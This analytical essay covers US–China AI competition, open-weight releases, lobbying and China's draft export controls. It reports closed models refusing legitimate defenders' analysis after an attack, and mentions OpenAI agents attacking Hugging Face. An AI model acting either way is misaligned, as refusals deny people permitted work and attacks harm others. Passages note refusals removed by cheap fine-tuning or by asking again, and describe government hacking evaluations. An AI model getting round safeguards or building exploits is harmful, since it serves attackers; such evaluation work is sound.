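Anthropic warns of a similar danger in its share filing, as summarized in *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). Distillation could make Anthropic's models less distinctive and let competitors sell similar ones for less, without its safety controls. The danger is greater if a competitor releases its model with open weights, because many companies can then run the copy and compete on price.

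### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two or more companies could. Railways are a standard example, since a second track costs as much as the first even when one could carry all the passengers. AI looks similar because training a model is expensive but answering one more question with it is cheap.

Goldstein and Salib think the resemblance is misleading. The important comparison is between the cost of training and the size of the market, and they give rough figures for OpenAI of $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to run it and more than $10 billion in revenue. A market that big has room for several companies. Customers also have different tastes, so some will pay for both ChatGPT and Claude.

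They add that followers can catch up cheaply. The cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months, so matching a $1 billion model would cost about $350 million after one year and $125 million after two. A leader has little time to charge high prices before competitors arrive. Google started with more money and computers, but two startups still overtook it.

The halving alone doesn't explain how a follower could be only six months behind for a small fraction of the cost, because after six months it would still have to pay about 60% of what the leader paid. To save more, it has to accept a somewhat weaker model or copy some of the leader's work. Goldstein and Salib rely partly on the weaker model being nearly as good, but the price of Fable suggests that a modest improvement can be worth a lot to some customers.

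Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, conclude the opposite, that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, find monopolies or near-monopolies elsewhere in the industry. Goldstein and Salib agree that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated than AI models. If Goldstein and Salib are right about the models, most of the profit could go to the companies that supply the chips.

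AI that improves AI could overturn their argument by letting the leader outpace its followers. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company's main plan is to use its models to build better ones, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

The sales figures don't yet show such a runaway lead. The evidence fits a market in which a few very large companies are safe from newcomers but not from one another, so pausing alone would be very risky for any of them.

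### Why a company gives away what its rivals sell

Meta earns its money from advertising. It needs good AI models to choose the ads and keep people on its apps, but it doesn't need to sell the models. If free models push down the price of AI, Meta loses little, while companies that depend on selling AI lose a lot. Economists call two products complements if people use them together, and a company usually gains when a complement of its own product gets cheaper. Nvidia gains from free models in the same way, because everyone who runs one needs chips.

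Meta can also get free help with its models. Sernau called Meta the "one clear winner" from the leak of LLaMA, because thousands of people were improving a design that Meta could put straight into its own products. Meta then adopted this as a strategy by deliberately releasing later Llama models.

The strategy also helped Meta's competitors. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Llama, and Arbel and Tokson cite reports that Meta then set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done so well.

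Meta still defends open models. In July 2026 it joined Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies in a letter urging Washington not to restrict them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the shock of Kimi K3. In August, Zuckerberg argued that openness makes AI safer. But the letter doesn't oblige anyone to release a model, and OpenAI and Google signed it while keeping their best models closed. The better Meta's models become, the more revenue it gives up by not selling them, so it could lose interest in openness.

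### Who gains from which claim about China

Companies with very different businesses all cite China, but they ask for different things:

| Who | What they ask for | What they would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of closed models | Action against distillation; tighter chip controls | Weaker low-cost competitors |
| Chip sellers | Freer exports | A very large market |
| Investors and open-model companies | Light regulation; no limits on open weights | Lower costs and faster growth |
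| Defense contractors | More military spending on AI | Government contracts |

Transformer gives examples from most of these groups. Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He later bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir has won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

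Some officials who set policy came from these companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was a managing director at Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan was a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. David Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI.

People who worry about AI's dangers have wealthy backers too. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, helped fund RAND and CSET and paid for a program that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. It is also Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses.

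Self-interest doesn't predict every position companies take. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on July 22 that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Within days, OpenAI and Google had signed the letter defending such models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only one left defending a business model that all three still depend on. OpenAI and Google have mixed interests, since both also release open models and Google rents out the computers that run them.

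### The lobbying record

Technology companies were using China to argue against regulation years before ChatGPT. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

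The first big fight over AI safety law was about California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, and the state passed the milder SB 53 a year later.

In 2025 the industry asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The head of a trade group called this moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran its own advertisements about the race on Facebook and television. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

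OpenAI used the argument even more broadly when the Trump administration asked for advice on its Action Plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, with at least one in every proposal. OpenAI cited China as a reason to build data centers faster, buy more AI for the government and loosen copyright limits on training data. The copyright request has some logic, since Chinese developers may train on books that American ones would have to license. But the same reasoning would excuse an American company from any law that a Chinese competitor ignores.

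The companies have since begun spending on elections. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't give the money to candidates). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favor the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs, one for California and one for other states.

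### Whether safety warnings are a bid for protection

Critics make the reverse accusation against companies that ask for safety rules. Some, including Sacks, suspect closed-model developers of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself.

The suspicion is reasonable because a rule with a fixed cost hurts small companies most. Scott Alexander assumed a developer would spend $25 million a year on safety tests. That is about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue, but it would bankrupt a startup with $10 million. Some rules could exclude open models altogether. An open-weight developer could not comply with a law that required it to monitor how people use its models and withdraw dangerous ones.

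Amodei replied to the accusation on July 27 in Anthropic's statement on open-weight models, writing that the company had never advocated banning them. He conceded that a ban on American businesses using them would protect American AI companies from competition. But he said it would not stop misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called less capable open models "a public good".

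The rules Anthropic supports are also poorly suited to keeping out startups. The main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue, and the federal law Amodei proposed would let the government block Anthropic's own models. If Anthropic mainly wanted protection from small competitors, it would not ask for rules that exempt them. Tests of the most powerful models could still burden a large open-weight competitor such as Moonshot.

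Anthropic gives the same warnings to prospective investors. In its S-1 filing, it states that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The filing is only weak evidence that Anthropic is sincere, because companies protect themselves from lawsuits by listing every risk they can think of. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates the danger. *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal, has published a similar warning, and it has no reason to protect Anthropic from competition by Moonshot.

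The accusation is harder to dismiss for distillation and chips, because the measures Anthropic wants there would hurt its Chinese competitors and do little harm to Anthropic. *The New Yorker*'s story about Altman is a reason to be cautious about any company that describes China's plans while asking for money or help.

### Motive and truth

An interested party may still be right. Nvidia, which would profit from the end of export controls, argues that they pushed China to build its own chips. Kyle Chan, who does not sell chips, told Congress the same thing. Anthropic would profit from a crackdown on distillation, but Reuters found independent evidence of widespread distillation in Chinese documents.

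A company can mislead people without saying anything false, and its motives can suggest what it will leave out. A chip seller will talk about the customers that Huawei gains under export controls, and is less likely to mention the computing power that China loses. A developer of closed models will describe what Chinese companies copied from it, but may spend less time on what they invented.

Claims about China's plans need the most checking, because few voters or legislators can test them. Wang's company sold AI services to the Pentagon, so his claim about spending needed confirmation from someone who didn't. The spending plans that Chan described to Congress in 2026 are evidence against Wang's claim, at least for private companies.

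## Why Chinese developers release open weights, and whether they will continue

Many of the Chinese models that worry American companies are free to download. Yet training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 costs around $200 million, according to *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, a discussion paper by Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) from the Indian think tank Takshashila. Once the weights are public, other businesses can sell access to the model in competition with its developer. How long Chinese companies will keep publishing weights depends on why they do it.

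### How widely people use the models

The best figures are for Alibaba's Qwen. Most come from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which also lists "derivatives", models made by altering an existing one. One of the counts below comes from *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The rest come from Kotasthane and colleagues.

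| Measure | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen downloads from Hugging Face | All downloads up to August 2026 | Over 1 billion |
| Public models derived from Qwen | March 2026 | Over 100,000 |
| Public models derived from Qwen | August 2026 | Over 200,000 |
| Chinese open models' share of use on OpenRouter | Late 2024 to late 2025 | Rose from 1.2% to nearly 30% |

Downloads don't measure how many people use a model. A company whose software fetches a fresh copy of Qwen every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that fetches it once and serves a million customers adds one. Counts of derivatives leave out the versions that businesses keep private and include many that nobody uses. Qwen's derivative count also includes other developers' work, such as some of the smaller versions of R1, which DeepSeek built on Qwen. That count doubled between March and August, but the two papers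 may have used different counting methods.

Software developers use OpenRouter to send requests to many companies' models. It doesn't count people who use ChatGPT's own app or businesses that buy directly from Anthropic, so its figure probably overstates China's share of all AI use. But it also doesn't count anyone who runs an open model on their own computers.

The OpenRouter figure combines DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM and the other Chinese open models, but there are other signs that people use some of them. DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in January 2025 to become the most downloaded free app in the United States, though this shows demand for a chatbot, not for weights. Cursor built its own model on Kimi K2.5, which is a better sign of demand for weights.

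### What two founders said

Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, has argued both for and against open weights. In March 2024, when Moonshot's Kimi was still closed, he told an interviewer that closed models would win because they attracted more talent and capital. He said that if he had the leading model, "open-sourcing it would very likely be irrational", though he thought companies that were behind might do it to stir things up.

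Moonshot was releasing its weights by August 2025, when another interviewer asked Yang whether it did so out of belief or as a market tactic. He said both. Openness did not improve the underlying model, he said, but it could bring in customers. For example, a startup could train a legal agent on Kimi K2, add its own tools, and get excellent results in the cases it cared about.

Yang's change of course fits what he had said about laggards. Moonshot did not have the leading model, and in January 2025 DeepSeek had shown how much attention an open release could attract. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks such attention helps Chinese startups find investors and staff. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI and former head of Google in China, says of Chinese companies that "they cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share". Open weights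 also help these companies win foreign customers who would not send their data to China.

Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, gave more idealistic reasons in 2024. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it earned his company respect. He said he wanted to reach the technical frontier, not make a quick profit. He also argued, more practically, that "moats created by closed source are temporary", since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up.

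Founders have a reason to make their strategies sound noble. But DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, so it has been under less pressure than most startups to earn money from its models. Respect also helps a company recruit scarce researchers.

### Selling something else

Alibaba has a simpler reason to release open weights because it runs China's largest cloud business. People who build products on a free Qwen model may rent Alibaba's computers to run them. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has said that open source benefits the company because it will "drive demand for AI". Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to September 2025, and its revenue from AI more than doubled. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of that growth came from customers whom Qwen attracted.

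This explanation doesn't fit DeepSeek or Moonshot, which have no comparable cloud business. Tsai himself says companies that only develop models struggle to make money from open ones.

Kotasthane and colleagues extend the idea to the whole Chinese economy. AI needs electricity and equipment, and China controls more than 80% of every stage of solar panel manufacturing, so it should gain when free models spread. But the connection is weak, because someone who runs Qwen on Nvidia chips in Texas may buy nothing from China, and closed models like ChatGPT also need electricity.

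### Hurting American companies

Cheap Chinese models put pressure on American prices. Luong compares Kimi K2.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored the same on the Artificial Analysis index in January 2026. Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens, and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81.

It is less clear that Chinese companies release weights in order to do this damage. If Moonshot spends $200 million on a model and gives it away, Moonshot bears the whole cost, but every competitor of OpenAI shares the benefit. That could make sense for a government, but it makes much less sense for a startup unless the startup also gains customers.

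Chinese developers also have many competitors at home. By early 2026, companies had registered 820 language models with China's internet regulator. Tsai recalled that after DeepSeek's breakthrough, Alibaba's AI team cancelled their holidays and slept on the office floor until they had a competitive model. Luong notes that Chinese customers are also less willing than others to pay for software. This domestic price war would probably have pushed prices down even if Chinese developers had not been thinking about OpenAI.

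Government subsidies make the price war easier to survive. Some provinces pay 20% to 50% of the cloud costs of training a model, and Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half. Cheap computing helps companies afford to give models away, but it helps closed models as much as open ones, so it is a weak explanation for why companies choose to release weights.

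### Learning from one another

Chinese labs publish their models, so each can build on the others' work instead of repeating it. Kai-Fu Lee compares this to a study group. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks a significant share of American spending on AI data centers is redundant because the closed labs work separately.

One example is the "mixture of experts" design, in which a model uses only the most relevant part of its weights for each token. DeepSeek did not invent it, but Luong credits R1 with popularizing it on a large scale in open models. Kimi K2 has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them, or about 3%, for each token, which makes it much cheaper to run than if it used them all.

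Sharing helps explain why Chinese AI has advanced so quickly with few chips. This collective benefit is a weaker explanation for why any particular company shares, because a lab could study everyone else's releases and keep its own model closed. Yang's remark that openness did not improve Kimi's base model suggests that Moonshot benefited by gaining customers.

Kotasthane and colleagues also suggest that giving models away may be less generous than it looks, because training them costs so little. They cite DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for R1, but that figure covers only teaching an existing model to reason, and the existing model had cost millions. They also estimate the cost of a frontier model in 2026 at $200 million, and a developer would need a good reason to give away something that expensive.

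### Prestige

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 wiped roughly $1 trillion off the value of technology stocks and showed that China could compete near the frontier. Later that year, the journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences published a special issue in which one paper called for a national open-source AI ecosystem and credited DeepSeek with raising China's international influence.

Kotasthane and colleagues find no evidence that the government played a part in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They think the warm foreign response persuaded officials to hold off on restricting open-weight releases and encourage them instead. So prestige is a good explanation of why Beijing has let companies keep releasing open weights, but not of why they started.

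### Whether a chip shortage is the reason

Another theory is that Chinese companies publish their weights because they lack the chips to serve foreign users themselves. Training takes a fixed number of chips for a few months, but the number needed to serve a model grows with every new customer. Serving a popular chatbot can take ten to a hundred times as many chips as training it did, so a company that trained its model on 10,000 chips might need between 100,000 and a million to serve a mass market. If the company publishes the weights instead, other people can run the model on their own chips.

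Kotasthane and colleagues reject this theory for two reasons. They report that Chinese cloud companies have idle chips, including older ones that can run models well enough. They also point out that Alibaba, which has more computing power than any other Chinese company, releases the most open models, while startups with few chips have often tried to keep theirs closed. If a chip shortage were the cause, one would expect the startups to be more open than Alibaba.

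Their first reason is doubtful, because they also write that Chinese cloud companies have been under pressure to raise their prices, which doesn't usually happen in a glut. Some idle chips may be of little use for the largest models. Even at half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would need 18 of Nvidia's H800 chips just to hold them.

The comparison with Alibaba is better evidence, but Alibaba has a cloud business to promote, so it might release models even if chips were plentiful. Moonshot is a fairer test. It was already subject to American chip controls in March 2024, when Yang was still defending closed models, so a chip shortage was not enough to make it release its weights.

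Webster makes a more modest claim. He lists coping with scarce chips as one of several reasons for startups to choose openness, because the scarcity makes it hard to serve users and train the next model at the same time. This is plausible. If Moonshot has too few chips to serve many American customers, it loses little when an American company such as Fireworks serves its model to them instead. On this account, the shortage strengthens a company's other reasons for openness but is not the main one.

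### A national doctrine or a series of company decisions

Luong's *Two Loops* gives the fullest account of open models as a national strategy. In the "digital loop", developers around the world adopt a free model and improve it, which leads more people to adopt it. In the "physical loop", Chinese factories, warehouses and robots use cheap models and produce data about the real world, which developers use to make better models. Luong argues that American chip controls target the digital loop and do little about the physical one. If so, the United States could stay ahead on benchmarks while China gained an advantage in industry.

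Kotasthane and colleagues quote the report as calling this approach "a coherent doctrine" rather than a second-best response to chip controls. But in the introduction, Luong calls it "an open question" whether China prefers this approach or was forced into it.

Some evidence suggests that the Chinese government has long preferred openness. Webster traces the official phrase "open source and openness" to the national AI plan of 2017. However, its drafters were thinking of open development in general rather than open-weight models, since Google had published the transformer only days earlier.

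The release of open weights looks more like a series of company decisions that the state found useful and then supported than like a government doctrine. Stanford HAI traces the turn to open weights to the labs' scramble to catch up after ChatGPT. If the government had wanted open weights from the start, Yang would have had little reason to defend closed models in 2024.

Luong could still be right about the effects, because a loop can work even if nobody planned it. But if a factory runs Qwen on its own computers, Alibaba receives no data for the physical loop unless the factory chooses to share it. Chinese companies can now list data as an asset on their balance sheets, which may encourage them either to sell it or to guard it. A closed model sold cheaply to the same factory could produce just as much useful data, so the physical loop is a better argument for cheap AI than for open weights.

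### What would end it

Each explanation implies a different reason to stop:

| Main reason for openness | When it would end |
|---|---|
| To win users and trust from behind | When a company takes the lead or has enough paying customers |
| To sell cloud services | When the users rent their computers from someone else |
| To hurt American companies' prices | When Chinese companies want to raise their own |
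| To learn from one another | When only a few labs remain, and each has more to hide than to learn |
| To gain prestige and influence | When Beijing thinks a release would cost more than it gained |
| To make up for scarce chips | When China has enough chips to serve foreign users |

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first time attending in person. He announced a 29-country AI cooperation organization, promised developing countries 5,000 places for AI training, and said that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some listeners concluded that he had decided in favor of open weights.

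Webster disagrees. That line came from the first of four "views" on AI, and the second called for awareness of risk and for AI that is secure and controllable. Xi ended the speech by asking for better ways to guard against loss of control. Chinese regulations routinely require both development and security without specifying which takes priority, and Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance them. The promises to developing countries support the prestige explanation, but the rest of the speech leaves Beijing free to close models whose risks it finds unacceptable.

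The government was already discussing limits when Xi spoke. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks that the Commerce Ministry led with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, starting in June. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. According to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), the talks became widely known when the *Financial Times* reported on them on July 21, four days after Xi's speech.

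Besides worrying about downloads, the officials wanted to stop Western buyers from acquiring China's advanced technology and its star startups, according to the *Financial Times* report summarized in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. This is evidence against a settled policy of openness. It fits a government that allows open models while they are useful but wants to keep what it considers most valuable.

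Webster thinks fear of dissidents is unlikely to bring on a crackdown on open models, because anyone who used one to organize against the Party would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor posts. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more likely trigger. An American and British government assessment found the best Chinese models significantly behind at hacking, so Beijing has not yet had to decide whether to allow the open release of a model with leading hacking abilities.

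### The draft export controls

On October 16 the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry published a draft revision of China's catalog of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The ministry said the change was routine, aimed at no particular country, and meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

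Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and the journalist Chan Ho-Him (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, describe which models the draft covers. The Commerce Ministry explained the exceptions to 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by China's state news agency. Together, they give this picture:

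- **Banned:** the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data; agents for national defense, critical infrastructure or core government work; AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code.
- **Restricted:** models with 2 trillion or more weights, or with certain world-leading abilities; AI technology that helps people find software vulnerabilities; some designs for AI chips.
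- **Restricted, but with an automatic license:** open-source releases; models that a Chinese company runs on its own cloud abroad; some joint research.
- **Outside the controls:** technology that is already public through open releases or academic papers; use of a Chinese model through an API, website or app; small versions that run on a customer's own device.

Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion weights, though the draft does not name them. Kimi K2, with 1 trillion, is below the threshold. K3's weights are already public, so the draft would not apply to them. Moonshot would need a license to publish the weights of a larger successor, but it would normally get one automatically.

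The draft restricts open release less than some private sales. If Moonshot installed a restricted model on a German bank's own computers, this would count as a technology export, and Moonshot would have to apply for a license. It would qualify for an automatic license if it published the same weights for everyone, including the bank. This rule makes more sense if Beijing values the influence and goodwill that open models bring than if it mainly wants to keep its best models away from foreigners.

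The rule on services favors the companies' commercial interests. Foreigners can keep paying DeepSeek or Alibaba to use even a restricted model, because the weights stay with the developer. So these controls would not stop a company from closing its next model and selling access to it.

The entries on hacking could matter more than the size threshold. A model that is very good at programming can usually find vulnerabilities and write malicious code. If officials applied those entries to general-purpose models, they could restrict or ban the release of powerful ones of any size. The ministry says that the controls are narrow and that most AI technology will remain free to export, which suggests it does not plan to apply the entries that broadly for now.

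### What happened after the draft

Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, without waiting for the final catalog. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, this included exports already in progress.

Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) attributes the news to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. The registrations cleared both companies to go on publishing weights and licensing them abroad. They did not open a new market, because foreigners were already using both companies' models, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration covered some models it had not yet released, according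 to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026).

Yuyuan Tantian presented the draft as good news for exporters. It noted that the ministry had said more about what it would leave alone than about what it would control (第一财经, *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用*, 2026), and said AI companies could "continue with their commercialization efforts as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). A state-linked account would be expected to say so, but some businesspeople agreed. The founder of a Chinese AI startup told 财联社 that small companies had previously had to guess where the legal limits were, so they had held back abroad (*DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心*, 2026).

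The quick registrations suggest that Beijing still wants Chinese models to spread, but they also mean that it now hears about the most important releases beforehand. In her Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so. To cut it off, officials might only have to stop granting the licenses automatically.

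The public could comment until November 15, and the ministries had apparently not published a final catalog by early December. Until they do, the licensing rules are only proposals, though companies already have to register.

Kotasthane and colleagues predict that restrictions on open models will begin around late 2028. They expect Beijing to act once a few companies dominate the Chinese market, foreign users have come to depend on Chinese models, and AI models have become a cheap commodity. Beijing might then delay foreign releases or limit access to the most capable models. Officials were already considering such steps in the June talks, much earlier than predicted, but the October draft exempts open releases from most of them.

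The companies could close their models before the government does. MiniMax raised $619 million when it went public in Hong Kong, and its shareholders will want profits. Meta did more than any other American company to popularize open models, yet reports in 2025 suggested that it might keep its next flagship closed. By Yang's reasoning in 2024, a Chinese company that took the lead would be irrational to give its model away. Chinese developers' main reason for openness will therefore weaken as their models improve.

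A decision to stop releasing weights would affect only new models. People around the world already have copies of Qwen and Kimi K3, and neither the companies nor Beijing can take them back.

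## What open weights do to the case for caution

If criminals get around the safeguards on a closed model, the company that sells access to it can repair the safeguards, ban the criminals or withdraw the model. A company that has published its model's weights can do none of these things, so it has to find any danger before the release.

### Why nobody can undo a release

Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte per weight, so it fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone who downloads it can copy it, and Moonshot cannot find or delete the copies. Moonshot published K3 under a custom license, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, but criminals are unlikely to obey it.

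Developers of closed models watch for suspicious requests and block them. These measures require control over access to the model, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Open-weight developers rely mainly on training the model to refuse harmful requests. But anyone who has the weights can undo this by training the model further on examples in which it complies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models together with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the cost at a few thousand dollars of compute.

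A developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to reverse. This works better for knowledge about viruses than for hacking, because a model that is good at programming already has many of a hacker's skills.

Some control over a model remains after its weights are released. The largest models need expensive chips, so many people use them through hosting companies, which can monitor customers and cut them off. An old model also becomes less dangerous as people fix the flaws it can find.

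### What users gain

Honest users also benefit from developers' lack of control over open-weight models. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to anyone, and it pays only for the computing. The developer cannot change or retire the copy the hospital depends on. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a rescue drone can run a model on board when it cannot wait for an answer from a distant data center.

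Outsiders can also do experiments that need access to the weights, including some safety research. They cannot read the weights as they would read a program, because the weights are trillions of numbers.

Open-weight models can also help defenders when closed models refuse. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help analyze the attack, but those models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish between studying an attack and launching one. The staff then used a compressed version of Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 to help work out what had happened.

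Closed-model developers could fix part of this problem by giving trusted defenders less restricted versions of their models. In Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, the Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster says some already do, but academics who study attacks find such access much harder to get.

### Two conclusions from the same five months

In April 2026 Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected users. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model was about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to attack it.

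Some people conclude that American caution is pointless because a comparable Chinese model will soon be free. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restrictions on American developers would keep the abilities of capable models from criminals elsewhere once such models are freely available. He also questions whether a few companies should control the most powerful AI.

The opposite argument is that Zhipu's model arrived in September because Anthropic's arrived in April. If followers copy the leading companies, the leaders' pace determines when everyone, including criminals, gets a new capability. Slower progress by the leaders would then give people more time to prepare.

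The two views predict different things if Anthropic had finished Mythos Preview three months later:

| | American model | Comparable open model | Defenders' head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | April | September | 5 months |
| Three-month delay, Zhipu works independently | July | September | 2 months |
| Three-month delay, half of Zhipu's progress is copying | July | Mid-October to early November | About 3.5 months |
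| Three-month delay, all of Zhipu's progress is copying | July | December | 5 months |

The table slightly overstates the effect of copying, since Zhipu could have kept learning from older models.

If Zhipu works independently, delays by an American developer give defenders less time with the new model before criminals have one like it. But Anthropic could help defenders by finishing the model on time and restricting who uses it. Between April and September, trusted users could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws while criminals had no open model as good. So even if Chinese developers copy nothing, the futility argument counts against delaying research but not against restricting release.

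If Zhipu copies everything, a delay in research also helps defenders. They keep their five-month head start and get three more months to replace old software before anyone has the new capability. Restricting access to the model would slow Zhipu further, because it has to query a model to distill it.

### The government tests of Kimi K3

Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on several popular tests, but UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found it much weaker than those models at hacking when they tested it in July, shortly before Moonshot published the weights.

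They used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. The most serious outcome is being able to run any code the attacker likes.

They also put the model into "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each. This table adds the American average on ExploitBench from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and The Decoder's report that GLM-5.2 produced no full exploits:

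| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full exploits | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the network attack once in ten attempts, while the two most successful American models did so six and seven times. If K3 had a 10% chance on each attempt, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker would usually do worse, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers gave K3 its initial access to the network.

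The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The results therefore don't show which model would be most useful to a criminal, who might get more from a weaker model that never refuses. Price matters too. AISI calculated that one full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was the weakest of the three, but an attacker could try it on about 70 targets for the price of one attempt with Opus.

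Open models improved quickly after July. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with an Anthropic model from June. The two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses, though neither completed the hardest one.

These later results are also some evidence that Chinese developers copy American ones. American models made an unusually large jump in hacking ability in spring 2026, and AISI warned in July that open models might not repeat it. Zhipu and Moonshot both seem to have made a similar jump about five months after the American models they matched. If they had been improving at their own steady pace, the American jump would have left them further behind. However, developers in both countries may simply have used the same published research.

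The House Homeland Security Committee believes that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. Officials who agree cannot easily argue that American caution is futile, because China would have less to take if American models improved more slowly.

### Safeguards and political bias

Someone who wants to misuse a Chinese model may not need to remove its safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. K3's safeguards did not stop it from building exploits or attacking the simulated network.

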